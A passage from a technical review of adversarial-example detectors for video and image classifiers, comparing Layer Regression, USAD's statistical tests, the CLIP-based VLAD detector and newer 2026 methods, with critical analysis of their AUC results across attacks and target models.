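*Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024), an earlier version of the work, sets the threshold by applying the percentile rule described above to the errors on the clean training inputs. This probably sets the threshold too low, because a network usually fits its training data better than new data. Yun and colleagues set their detector's threshold using separate clean images. They aimed for a false positive rate of 5% and got 5.58% on 5,000 further images.

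Choosing which layers m uses as input involves a trade-off. The first layer's output changes least under attack, but the final features are hard to predict from it, so errors are large even on clean inputs. The layer just before the final features makes prediction easy, but the attack has already changed its output, so m may correctly predict the wrong features. Mumcu and Yilmaz tested four choices on DeiT, an image transformer, with CIFAR-100. PIF is an attack that adds noise in patches.

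| Layers used for the prediction | AUC, PGD | AUC, PIF |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 8, 13 and 17 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Last | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The results fit the trade-off, but they also show how much the choice of layers matters. The recommended procedure is to pick three layers at random from between one fifth and four fifths of the way through the network. Both middle rows satisfy that rule, yet their AUCs under PIF differ by more than 0.2. The main results for DeiT on CIFAR-100 use layers 5, 6 and 7 and report the same AUCs for these two attacks. So although m trains only on clean data, its inputs were chosen partly using attacked data.

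On video, the slices are a tiny part of each layer. For the 3D network CSN, they cover four channels, three time steps and a 7 × 7 patch. An attack on frames outside the slice may leave v almost unchanged while still moving the final features, which would make the attack easier to detect. But such a small slice gives m little information about the rest of the clip, so its errors on clean clips grow. The supplement describes CSN, while the published video results are for MViT and X3D, so it isn't clear which settings produced them.

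### Do attacks move late layers more than early ones?

Mumcu and Yilmaz motivate the method with a conjecture. If a₁ is the output of the first layer and a_n is the output of the last, then for an adversarial input x̂ made from x,

‖a₁(x̂) − a₁(x)‖∞ < ‖a_n(x̂) − a_n(x)‖∞.

An attack limits the change at the input and maximises it at the output, so the change in the network's features should be small in the early layers and large in the late ones.

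As written, the inequality compares quantities in different units. The last layer's outputs are probabilities, so the right-hand side can never exceed 1, but the first layer's outputs have no such limit. In a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 1,000 and dividing the next layer's weights by 1,000 would make the left-hand side 1,000 times as large without changing the network's answer for any clip. The inequality can therefore change from true to false without any change in how the attack works.

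The 2024 version presents the inequality as a theorem, but its proof assumes that the perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, which is most of what it needs to prove. The 2025 version more accurately calls the inequality a conjecture.

The experimental check of the conjecture uses a better measure:

‖a(x̂) − a(x)‖₂ / (‖a(x̂)‖₂ + ‖a(x)‖₂).

This relative change lies between 0 and 1 at every layer, and rescaling a layer doesn't affect it. Mumcu and Yilmaz report that PGD on ResNet-50 produces a larger relative change in the second-to-last layer than in the first, as expected, but this result covers only one attack on one image network. The measure also makes a layer look more stable when its outputs are all far from zero. For example, a move from (0, 1) to (0, 3) gives 0.5, but a move of the same size from (100, 101) to (100, 103) gives 0.007.

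Layer Regression doesn't actually need the conjecture. Write e for the error on the clean input, D for the distance that the attack moves the final features, and δ for the distance that it moves m's prediction. By the triangle inequality, the error on the attacked input is at least D − e − δ, so it must exceed the clean error whenever

D > 2e + δ.

All of these are distances in the same layer, so they can be compared directly. Detection depends on the attack moving the final features by more than the normal prediction error, while moving the prediction much less. A useful detector needs somewhat more than this, because its threshold has to separate attacked clips from other clean clips, some of which are hard to predict.

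The results of Yun and colleagues are more informative about how perturbations grow. They measured the average squared change per feature at each layer and divided it by the change at the previous layer to get a growth factor. They compared the growth factors for attacks with those for harmless changes to the same images, such as crops, flips and random noise. Both kinds of change pass through the same layers, so differences in scale between layers cancel out. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, at least one growth factor exceeded its harmless range for 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly changed ones.

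The single largest growth factor also made up 70% of the total on average, which suggests a sudden jump at one or two steps instead of steady growth. That figure is less reliable because it adds up raw growth factors from layers with different scales, so a step with large weights would dominate the total for any input. Some images attacked with the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack (a standard bundle of strong attacks) stayed within the harmless range at every step.

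The best layers for detection depend on the attack. Wójcik and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and rebuild it, on clean features from several layers of image classifiers. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar features well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error is a sign of attack. For most attacks, the last two blocks of layers separated clean from attacked images best, but for FGSM, the layers after the first block did. FGSM, a one-step attack, apparently makes even the early features look abnormal, while under PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner the features look normal until later layers.

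This could matter for Layer Regression on video, since FGSM-v should also disturb the early features that m relies on. These unfamiliar inputs might make m's predictions far off, which would help detection, or shift them in the same direction as the attack, which would hurt it. The video test used only PGD-v and flickering, so it doesn't show which would happen with FGSM-v.

### Testing a set of inputs

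Statistical adversarial detection tests whether a batch of new inputs comes from the same distribution as a reference set of clean ones, and flags the batch as a whole if it does not. It uses batches because a single attacked input may look only slightly unusual, but fifty of them together can differ clearly from fifty clean ones.

The standard way to measure the difference is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel k, a similarity score that is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For reference inputs x and x′ and new inputs y and y′,

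MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E means the average over random pairs. If both sets come from one distribution, pairs within a set are as similar on average as pairs across sets, and the result is zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each set but 0.4 across them, MMD² is 0.4.

The statistic is rarely exactly zero for real samples, so the detector uses a permutation test to estimate how large a value could arise by chance. The test pools the two sets, splits the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the statistic, repeating this many times. If the real split gives a higher value than nearly all the random ones, the test flags the batch. *USAD* uses 100 random splits and a significance level of 5%, so it flags a batch only if at most four random splits match or exceed the real value.

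This test is attractive because its false alarm rate is guaranteed. The two sets are exchangeable if swapping inputs between them doesn't change the joint probability of the data. If they are exchangeable and the new inputs are clean, the real split behaves like any other random split, so its chance of ranking in the top 5% is at most 5%, whatever the network or kernel.

The guarantee doesn't help the test catch attacks, and MMD needs fairly large batches to catch them. Against PGD with a pixel limit of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, an MMD test on network features caught 83% of batches of 50 attacked images but only 29% of batches of 10.

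### USAD: spread and sensitivity

*USAD* argues that MMD mainly detects shifts in the average features, while attacks often change how spread out the features are and how strongly they react to noise. It replaces MMD with a statistic for each of these effects.

Variance discrepancy compares the spread of the two sets. With the Gaussian kernel that *USAD* uses, the spread V of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between different members, and the statistic is

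VD = (V_reference − V_new)².

If the average similarity is 0.7 between pairs of reference images and 0.5 between pairs of new images, the spreads are 0.3 and 0.5, and VD is 0.04. The attacked set may be more or less spread out than the clean one.

Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) measures how sensitive an input's features are to noise. The detector makes 200 copies of each input, adds different faint random noise to each copy, and computes the features of every copy. The covariance matrix of those features describes how far and in which directions the noise moves them. The noise should move them farther when the input is near a decision boundary. PCD then applies the MMD formula to the two sets of covariance matrices.

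The full test combines VD and PCD into one statistic, tᵀ Σ_A⁻¹ t, where t = (VD, PCD) and Σ_A is the covariance matrix of VD and PCD on clean data. Weighting by Σ_A⁻¹ avoids counting evidence that the two measures share twice. The detector then runs a permutation test on this statistic.

With only ten attacked images in the batch, under the same PGD attack as before, the full test caught every batch. An attacker who optimised against the test reduced this to 82%. Without that optimisation, VD alone also caught every batch, while PCD alone caught 49%. VD also needs much less computation than PCD, which on video would need the features of 8,000 noisy frames to check one 40-frame clip.

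Attacks are much harder to detect in batches that mix clean and attacked inputs. With batches of 50 images and a pixel limit of 8/255, *USAD* caught 65% of batches when a tenth of the images were attacked, 15% when a twentieth were, and 5% when only one was, which is no better than the false alarm rate. *USAD* also shows that halving the share of attacked inputs requires about four times as many samples for the same chance of detection.

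The image results make it look unlikely that a detector could catch the One Frame Attack by using the frames of a clip as its batch. The attack would alter only one frame of a 32-frame clip, about 3% of the batch, and an even smaller share of a longer clip. Detection might still work, because the attacked frame's features might stand out more than those of an attacked photo, and a model with memory could carry the effect into later frames.

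### Forty frames from one clip

*USAD* includes a small experiment that treats frames as the batch. It applied the sparse attack of Wei and colleagues to 65 UCF-101 videos from the first two classes in alphabetical order (applying eye make-up and archery). For each successful attack, it took 40 frames from the clean video and 40 from the adversarial version, and ran permutation tests between clean and adversarial frames from the same class. The rates given earlier come from this experiment: 81.5% detection, and 0.0% false positives in comparisons between clean clips.

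The detection rate matches 53 videos out of 65, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 89%. *USAD* doesn't give the number of clean comparisons. If there were also 65, zero false alarms would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.5%.

A bigger problem is that frames from different clips aren't exchangeable. If two clean archery clips are filmed in different places, one outdoors and one in a hall, the average similarity might be 0.9 between frames of the same clip and 0.3 between frames of different clips. MMD² is then 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. A random split puts about half of each clip in each group, so the groups are nearly alike and MMD² is close to zero. The real split has a larger MMD² than all the random ones, so the test flags a clean clip because it shows a different place.

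Movement causes the same problem for VD. If one clip shows an archer standing still in front of a fixed camera and in the other the camera pans across a field, the second clip has a larger spread. Random splits even out the spread between the two sets, so the difference between the actual clips again looks extreme. The 5% guarantee doesn't cover either case, because it assumes that frames are interchangeable between the sets, and frames from one clip are not.

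Given this, a false alarm rate of 0.0% is surprising if the clean pairs came from different videos, but easy to explain if they came from the same one. A clip compared with an exact copy of itself has a VD of zero, and two stretches of one continuous shot would often be close to that. The description of the experiment doesn't make clear which kind of pair was used, or whether the test compared each adversarial clip with its own clean original. If it did, the 81.5% is little evidence of how useful the method would be in practice, since a defender who had the original could just subtract one clip from the other.

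Another difficulty is that the reference set must come from the same class as the clip, but a detector in use has no access to the true class. It could use the predicted class instead, so that an attacked juggling clip labeled as skydiving would be compared with clean skydiving clips. That would probably make attacks easier to catch, but it would also flag clean clips that the model misclassifies. A reference set drawn from all classes would be worse. Its frames would show hundreds of scenes, so any single clip, clean or attacked, would have an abnormally small spread by comparison.

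A defender could keep VD or PCD but compute one score for each whole clip, then set the threshold with a rule from Yun and colleagues. The defender sorts the scores of n clean inputs that were not used to build the detector and takes the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the lowest, where α is the desired false positive rate. With 99 clean clips and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th score. The rule requires whole clips to be exchangeable, which is reasonable if they come from separate videos of the same kind that the system will process in use.

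Even then, the threshold holds only while the detector sees the same kind of video. On images, *USAD*'s two statistics flagged 8% and 10% of clean batches, instead of 5%, when the photos came from a newer collection made to resemble CIFAR-10. Yun and colleagues found that severe but harmless changes in the data could also cause too many false alarms in their detector. Resetting the threshold with clean images from the new conditions brought the rate back to 4.5–5.4% in all five cases they tried. An operator who installs a new camera or changes how the software compresses video would therefore have to collect new clean clips before trusting the alarm rate again.

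## Detectors that ask a second model

An attack can give a juggling clip features typical of skydiving, but the clip still shows juggling. If a second classifier labels it correctly, a detector can treat the disagreement between the two models as evidence of tampering. The reasoning is that attackers tune a perturbation to one network's weights. An unrelated network has different weights, and often different training data and a different way of handling time, so the same tiny changes should affect it little more than random noise would.

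This approach doesn't depend on what the perturbation looks like. A fixed texture that cancels out between neighbouring frames, and that shuffling leaves in place, should still make the two models disagree if it fools only the target model. The second model doesn't need to label the attacked clip correctly, as long as it doesn't make the same mistake as the target model. But it does need to be right about most clean clips. If the detector flagged every clip on which the two labels differed, and the second model was right about 60% of the clean clips that the target model classified correctly, the other 40% would be false alarms.

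### How VLAD works

Mumcu and Yilmaz built VLAD (vision-language attack detection) around CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP scores how well a text describes an image. It has one network for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained together on captioned pictures. Each network outputs a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a picture and its caption should get similar embeddings. Anyone can therefore use CLIP as an action classifier by giving it the names of the actions.

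VLAD checks a clip as follows:

1. The target model outputs its class probabilities, p.
2. CLIP's text network computes an embedding t_k for each of the K class names. These stay the same for every clip, so it only has to do this once.
3. CLIP's image network computes an embedding v_n for each of the clip's 32 frames.
4. VLAD measures the similarity between every frame and every class name, then averages over the frames: S_k = (1/32) Σ v_n·t_k.
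5. Softmax turns these K averages into CLIP's class probabilities, c.
6. The detection score is s = ½ [KL(p‖c) + KL(c‖p)], the same symmetric form that AdvIT uses.
7. VLAD flags the clip if s exceeds a threshold set at a chosen percentile of the scores of clean videos.

VLAD needs no attack examples, no training and no access to the target model's internals. Its average AUC was 0.91 over 16 combinations of attack and target model.

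The averaging in step 4 gives some protection against sparse attacks. Even if the One Frame Attack disturbed CLIP's embedding of the altered frame, the averages would move by only 1/32 of that change.

### Raw probabilities or a single label

One version of VLAD compares CLIP's output with the target model's raw probabilities. The other first replaces those probabilities with a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class. The one-hot version needs only the predicted label, so it could also protect a model that doesn't output its probabilities.

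If o is a one-hot vector, the formula gives every clip an infinite score, attacked or not. KL(o‖c) reduces to −log c_y, but KL(c‖o) contains a term c_k log(c_k/0) for every other class. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so each of those terms is infinite. Mumcu and Yilmaz don't describe any smoothing of the zeros, although a working program must avoid the problem somehow.

A common remedy is to replace each zero with a tiny number ε. The score is then approximately

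s ≈ ½ [−log c_y + (1 − c_y) log(1/ε) − H(c)],

where H(c) is the entropy of CLIP's output. The first two terms depend only on c_y, and both grow as it falls. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the second contributes up to 6.9 to the score, while the entropy can subtract at most 3.0 with 400 classes. So the one-hot score mainly measures how improbable the predicted class is according to CLIP. If the program instead leaves out the infinite direction, the score depends on nothing else.

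The table shows both scores for five clips of juggling. The probabilities are for juggling, skydiving and archery, in that order, and the one-hot scores use ε = 10⁻⁶.

| Clip | Target model | CLIP | Raw score | One-hot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.85 |
| Attacked, confident wrong label | 0.04, 0.95, 0.01 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.63 | 5.93 |
| Attacked, narrow wrong label | 0.38, 0.40, 0.22 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.21 | 5.93 |
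| Clean, CLIP wrong | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | 1.79 | 6.97 |
| Attacked, both models fooled | 0.04, 0.95, 0.01 | 0.15, 0.80, 0.05 | 0.12 | 1.19 |

For the second clip, the raw score is half the sum of (p_k − c_k) log(p_k/c_k) over the classes. The three terms are 1.89, 1.17 and 0.21, so the raw score is 1.63.

The two versions differ most on the third clip, where "skydiving" is only narrowly the top class. The clip's raw score is barely higher than the first clean clip's, but its one-hot score is the same as the confident attack's. This could matter for flickering attacks, which often leave the wrong class with a low probability. The raw score may work better with hundreds of classes than it does here, because a target model that spreads its probability over many classes also differs from a CLIP output concentrated on one action.

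### Other scores, and speed

Mumcu and Yilmaz tried alternatives to this score on video, but only on 500 clips from ten classes, a small basis for choosing a score for all 400 classes. They ran a fuller comparison on photographs of traffic signs in *Fast and Lightweight Vision-Language Model for Adversarial Traffic Sign Detection* (2024). The paper presents ViLAS, which applies VLAD's method to single images and replaces CLIP with a smaller vision-language model trained on the signs. The KL score had an average AUC of 0.94 over four attacks and four target models. A much simpler score, p_y − c_y, subtracts the second model's probability for the predicted class from the target model's, and had an average AUC of 0.93.

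The simple score may not do as well on video because it can never exceed p_y, which averaged only 0.06 when flickering fooled CSN. A clean clip to which the target model gives 0.90 and CLIP gives 0.70 scores 0.20, which is higher than a flickering clip with that average p_y could score. In the three-class table, the first clean clip and the narrow attack both score 0.20.

VLAD processes 78 to 290 frames per second, depending on the hardware, so 32 frames take about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. That is fast enough to keep up with an ordinary camera. A graphics card makes a big difference. In the traffic-sign work, CLIP took 9.3 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics card but 334 milliseconds on a desktop processor, so 32 frames would take almost 11 seconds on the processor. The smaller model took 4.4 milliseconds on the card and 18.5 on the processor.

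### When CLIP doesn't know the subject

When Mumcu and Yilmaz replaced their own model in ViLAS with CLIP, the average AUC on traffic signs fell from 0.94 to 0.43, which is below chance. Fine-tuning CLIP on the signs raised the AUC only to 0.44.

CLIP's AUC was below 0.5 in 13 of the 16 cases, and the three exceptions, at 0.68, 0.90 and 0.94, were all PGD attacks. CLIP may have been unable to tell the signs apart and given all K classes about the same probability. KL(p‖c) would then be roughly log K − H(p), the confidence measure that Hendrycks and Gimpel tried, and the detector would just flag high confidence. That would catch PGD attacks, but attacks that leave the model unsure would get lower scores than clean images.

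A missing scaling step could have the same effect. The similarity between two embeddings lies between −1 and 1, so softmax applied directly to similarities makes one class at most e², or about 7.4, times as probable as another. With 400 classes, no class can then have a probability above about 1.8%. CLIP normally multiplies the similarities by a large factor learned in training. The published ViLAS formula includes no such factor, though the code may.

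Kinetics-400 suits CLIP better because the scenery helps identify the action. But actions defined by motion, like the gestures in Jester, are a problem for VLAD whatever CLIP has learned, because step 4 gives the same average for any frame order. Playing a left swipe backwards turns it into a right swipe without changing CLIP's probabilities. Since "swiping left" and "swiping right" can't both have a probability above 0.5, CLIP must give the correct name 0.5 or less for at least one of the two clips. Many clean gestures would therefore look suspicious.

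A vision-language model that processes frames in order could avoid this problem, but it would probably resemble the target model more closely, so an attack on one might transfer more easily to the other.

### Honest disagreement

The fourth clip in the table is clean and the target model labels it correctly, but CLIP mistakes it for skydiving. Both of the clip's scores are higher than those of the confident attack, so any threshold that flags the attack also flags this clip. CLIP might make this mistake if the juggler stood on a hilltop with sky all around.

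VLAD also gives a high score when CLIP is right and the target model misclassifies a clean clip, but the tests by Mumcu and Yilmaz exclude such clips. In use, VLAD would face mistakes by both models. If the clean videos used to set the threshold include clips that the target model misclassifies, the false positive rate can stay near its chosen level, but the threshold will be higher and VLAD will miss more attacks.

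CLIP's mistakes are also likely to cluster in particular classes. If the class names "country line dancing" and "tango dancing" got similar probabilities for most dance clips, the false-alarm rate for those clips would be far above a 5% average. Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class would make the rates more even, but the defender would need enough clean clips of every class.

### Attacks that fool both models

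An attack that transfers to CLIP makes the target model and CLIP predict the same wrong label. The last clip in the table has lower scores than the first clean clip because both models label it skydiving with fairly high confidence.

The traffic-sign work gives the best evidence on how similar the two models can be. ViLAS uses the image network ResNet50. Its average AUC was 0.95 to 0.98 on three target models with different designs, but 0.89 on ResNet152, a deeper network of the same family. When Mumcu and Yilmaz also used ResNet50 as the target model, the AUC against PGD fell to 0.13, so the two models tended to agree more on attacked images than on clean ones.

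Even in that test, the AUC was 0.81 against FGSM, 0.84 against adversarial patches and 0.92 against simulated light. Mumcu and Yilmaz attribute this to the text network, but those attacks may transfer between models less well than PGD does. A comparison with a second ResNet50 trained without text would show which explanation is right. The recommendation to pick an image network as different as possible from the target model is sound either way.

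Keeping the second model independent of the target is becoming harder because developers now also use CLIP as a starting point for action classifiers. If the target model contains CLIP's image network, VLAD compares two closely related models. This matters because, as Lu and colleagues show, the gradients that guide an attack on a public network differ from those for a fine-tuned copy only through the changes that fine-tuning makes. Their experiments didn't involve VLAD, but a lightly tuned copy of CLIP would be an obvious weak point.

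CLIP is also vulnerable to attacks aimed at it. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) used CLIP to recognise images from unfamiliar classes, with an AUC of 0.95. Perturbations that changed each colour value by at most 1 part in 255 reduced the AUC to below 0.10. An attacker who knows about VLAD could try to fool CLIP and the target model together.

### Detectors for images from 2026

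Several detectors from 2026 use vision-language models on still images, but most do not compare two classifiers. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents A⁴D, a detector that does not use the target model's output. It measures how well an image matches ten fixed descriptions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". It standardises the ten similarities using 200 clean images, then combines them into one score along the direction in which the clean images vary most.

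On a 200-class image set, A⁴D's AUC against FGSM, PGD and two similar attacks was between 0.83 and 0.998 for four target models. It was only 0.63 to 0.86 against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, whose perturbations follow the edges in the picture and look less like noise. Detection also depends heavily on the wording of the descriptions. "An image with noise" is one of the ten used, but "A noisy image" hardly separated clean from attacked images. Krakover and colleagues chose the descriptions by their results on validation data, so the detector relies somewhat more on attack examples than the term "zero-shot" suggests.

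A⁴D works because perturbations made for other classifiers also shift CLIP's embeddings, so CLIP isn't immune to them. VLAD depends on CLIP still favouring the right action despite such shifts. Both methods can work because an embedding can move towards "corrupted pixels" without moving from "juggling" to "skydiving".

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector for attacks on CLIP-style models that uses the attacked model itself. The detector compares an image with 70 general descriptions in seven categories, such as animals, food and vehicles. It condenses the similarities into 43 numbers, including how much they change when the image is slightly blurred or shifted, and a small network trained on clean and attacked images classifies the result. When the network was trained with PGD as the only attack,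 its AUC against four other attacks was between 0.90 and 0.998. Against attacks that took the detector into account, the average AUC was 0.79 on one dataset and 0.84 on another. On Tiny-ImageNet, the classifier's maximum probability had a higher AUC than the detector in 6 of 15 static tests.

*GeoDetect* (2026) also protects vision-language models, and looks for embeddings that lie away from the region that clean data occupy. In *VALD* (not to be confused with VLAD), Kadvil and Tal (2026) first check whether an image's content stays stable under harmless transformations, then look for discrepancies between text embeddings in the harder cases.

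A⁴D and the response-profile detector have results only on still images. On video, false alarms on single frames would add up, as with PAT. With a 5% false-alarm rate per frame, a detector that flags a clip when any frame looks suspicious would flag 81% of clean 32-frame clips if its errors were independent, and fewer if they cluster. Averaging the frame scores instead would reduce the effect of a one-frame attack on the clip's score. Compression artefacts and motion blur may also match A⁴D's descriptions of damaged images. A flicker that shifts a whole frame's colour adds no noise for those descriptions to match. The full response-profile detector processes four versions of each image, which takes about 29 milliseconds, so checking 32 frames one at a time would take nearly a second.

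## How detection varies with the attack and the classifier

Most video detectors have been tested on only one or two attacks. AdvIT's AUC of 97% on UCF-101, for example, comes from one sparse attack on one CNN-LSTM model. But an operator can't choose the attack and may need to protect a very different classifier. Mumcu and Yilmaz provide the most complete test of how much the attack and classifier matter. They ran AdvIT, a shuffling detector and two versions of their own detector, VLAD, on every combination of four attacks and four target models.

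### Sixteen combinations of attack and model

For each target model, the experiments used between 7,700 and 8,000 Kinetics-400 videos, drawn at random from those the model classified correctly, with 3 to 20 videos per class. Of these, 80% were reserved for choosing thresholds, which don't affect an AUC. The other 20% gave each test about 1,550 clean videos and as many adversarial versions, all of which fooled the model. The attacks used the settings their developers had proposed, and none was designed to evade the detectors.

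| Attack | Target model | VLAD, one-hot | VLAD, raw probabilities | Shuffling | AdvIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-v | CSN | 0.937 | 0.967 | 0.841 | 0.842 |
| PGD-v | SlowFast | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.211 | 0.970 |
| PGD-v | MViT | 0.934 | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.936 |
| PGD-v | X3D | 0.970 | 0.989 | 0.762 | 0.924 |
| FGSM-v | CSN | 0.895 | 0.824 | 0.620 | 0.429 |
| FGSM-v | SlowFast | 0.933 | 0.870 | 0.400 | 0.513 |
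| FGSM-v | MViT | 0.837 | 0.759 | 0.920 | 0.384 |
| FGSM-v | X3D | 0.951 | 0.776 | 0.495 | 0.466 |
| One Frame | CSN | 0.904 | 0.680 | 0.694 | 0.370 |
| One Frame | SlowFast | 0.935 | 0.797 | 0.495 | 0.451 |
| One Frame | MViT | 0.876 | 0.719 | 0.907 | 0.570 |
| One Frame | X3D | 0.926 | 0.572 | 0.505 | 0.581 |
| Flickering | CSN | 0.883 | 0.548 | 0.629 | 0.252 |
| Flickering | SlowFast | 0.878 | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.267 |
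| Flickering | MViT | 0.870 | 0.265 | 0.651 | 0.341 |
| Flickering | X3D | 0.906 | 0.455 | 0.596 | 0.540 |
| Average | | 0.911 | 0.736 | 0.645 | 0.552 |

With this many videos, a detector that guessed at random would score within about 0.02 of 0.5 in 95% of tests. Most of the differences in the table are far too large to be due to chance, but results such as 0.495 and 0.513 are indistinguishable from guessing.

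The one-hot version of VLAD, which uses only the target model's predicted label, has the best average and never drops below 0.837. It beats both AdvIT and shuffling in 12 of the 16 cases. AdvIT does better against PGD-v on SlowFast, and shuffling does better on MViT against every attack except flickering. Mumcu and Yilmaz count only two exceptions because they use the higher score of VLAD's two versions in each case. The count of 12 is fairer because an operator would have to pick one version without knowing the attack.

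VLAD's scores may also depend on the number of action classes. In the preliminary test that guided the choice of score, which used 500 videos from ten classes, the one-hot version averaged 0.99 against PGD-v and FGSM-v on MViT. In the main test, which used 400 classes, VLAD averaged 0.89 against the same attacks on the same model. This drop would be expected if CLIP is less accurate when choosing among 400 action names, many of them similar, but the two tests may also have differed in other ways.

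### Differences between attacks

Averaging over the four target models shows how each detector responds to each attack.

| Detector | PGD-v | FGSM-v | One Frame | Flickering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvIT | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Shuffling | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| VLAD, raw probabilities | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| VLAD, one-hot | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| All four | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

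AdvIT detects PGD-v very well but does no better than chance against the other three attacks. It fails against flickering because warping an earlier frame keeps that frame's colour. Its failure against FGSM-v is more surprising. FGSM-v and PGD-v both add grainy noise to every pixel of every frame, so a detector that responded to the noise itself should do reasonably well against both. AdvIT's score seems to depend at least as much on how the attack changes the target model's output as on the noise.

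Mumcu and Yilmaz conclude from the averages in the last row that flickering is the stealthiest of the four attacks and PGD-v the least stealthy. That ranking holds for the average across these detectors, but individual detectors can rank the attacks differently. Shuffling, for example, is slightly worse at detecting FGSM-v than at detecting flickering. On images, variance discrepancy, one of the two statistics in *USAD*, ranks FGSM and PGD in the opposite order from AdvIT. With a pixel limit of 1/255 and batches of 50 images, variance discrepancy caught 79% of FGSM batches, 65% of PGD batches, 51% of Carlini-Wagner batches and 26% of AutoAttack batches. It measures how spread out the features are, and FGSM changed that spread the most.

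Training the same detector on different data can change which attack is harder to detect. *PAT* reports results for two versions of its detector. The version trained on random noise did worse against the dense attack than the sparse one. The version trained on real adversarial videos did better against the dense attack, with an AUC of 99.8%, compared with 93.4% against the sparse attack.

### Differences between models

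The same AUCs, averaged over the four attacks instead, look like this:

| Detector | CSN | SlowFast | MViT | X3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvIT | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Shuffling | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| VLAD, raw probabilities | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| VLAD, one-hot | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| All four | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The target model's architecture affects different detectors in different ways. Shuffling works best on MViT and worst on SlowFast, with a gap of 0.44, while both versions of VLAD do worst on MViT and the raw version does best on SlowFast. These differences largely cancel in the averages in the last row, where the best and worst models are only 0.07 apart. Mumcu and Yilmaz base their conclusion that architecture makes no significant difference on that row.

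They also call MViT the most defensible model and SlowFast the least. Without shuffling, SlowFast moves from last place to first, with an average of 0.76, compared with 0.75 for X3D and 0.71 for CSN and MViT. These differences matter because an operator doesn't get the average performance of the four detectors. With shuffling, the detector ranges from fairly good to worse than guessing, depending on the target model.

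These results don't show how transformers differ from 3D CNNs either, because MViT is the only transformer tested. Shuffling does much better on MViT than on any of the CNNs, but its averages on the CNNs also vary, from 0.43 to 0.70.

One-hot VLAD varies least between models, with a gap of 0.06. VLAD's results varied more between target models when Mumcu and Yilmaz later tested it on images, using 1,000 ImageNet photos and seven attacks. Its AUC was 0.93 to 0.96 with VGG19 as the target, 0.85 to 0.94 with ViT, and 0.77 to 0.82 with ResNet50. Its consistency on video could therefore be partly due to which four models they chose.

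### Why some AUCs fall below 0.5

Fourteen of the 64 AUCs in the sixteen-case table are below 0.5: eight for AdvIT, four for shuffling and two for raw VLAD. Two of the shuffling results are 0.495, which is about what guessing would give. The other twelve are too low to be guessing, and in those cases the detector tends to rate clean videos as more suspicious than adversarial ones.

Reversing the score wouldn't help much, because the operator doesn't know which attack to expect. A reversed AdvIT would have an average AUC of 0.65 against flickering but only 0.08 against PGD-v.

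Low confidence may explain poor detection. AdvIT, shuffling and raw VLAD all measure how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and flat probabilities have less room to change. Suppose an attacked juggling clip gets 0.35 for juggling, 0.40 for skydiving and 0.25 for archery. The detector alters the clip, and the probabilities become 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The label returns to "juggling", so the alteration has defeated the attack, but the symmetric KL score is only 0.05. A clean clip that goes from 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 to 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08 keeps its label and scores 0.12. If most clips behaved like these two, the AUC would be far below 0.5.

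The same study reports the target model's confidence under each attack, which allows a rough test of this explanation. Attacks are best compared on the same model, because some models are probably more confident than others on clean clips, and the study doesn't report clean-clip confidence. Each model gives six pairs of attacks, except SlowFast, which gives five because two of its attacks have identical entries. If low confidence is the cause, the attack that leaves the model less confident should have the lower AUC in each of the 23 pairs.

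This holds in 21 of the 23 pairs for AdvIT and 20 for raw VLAD, but only 14 for shuffling. It also holds in 20 pairs for one-hot VLAD, which never uses the target model's confidence, so confidence must partly be a proxy for another factor. A weak attack may only change the predicted label to a similar action, such as from "juggling balls" to "juggling fire", and CLIP may also score that label as plausible.

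The two versions of VLAD give a cleaner comparison because they use the same videos and the same CLIP output, and differ only in whether they keep the target model's probabilities (raw) or replace them with the label (one-hot). The average AUC is 0.51 lower on flickering than on PGD-v for the raw version, but only 0.06 lower for the one-hot version. Raw VLAD did worse than chance in two cases, both with flickering, and switching to one-hot raised the AUC from 0.265 to 0.870 on MViT and from 0.455 to 0.906 on X3D. Low confidence therefore explains nearly all of VLAD's weaker detection of flickering, as Mumcu and Yilmaz also argue.

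Low confidence probably explains much of AdvIT's poor detection, but not all of it. FGSM-v left X3D with an average confidence of 0.66 in the wrong class, which isn't especially low, and AdvIT's AUC was still 0.466. The study didn't test a version of AdvIT that compares only labels, which would show how much confidence matters.

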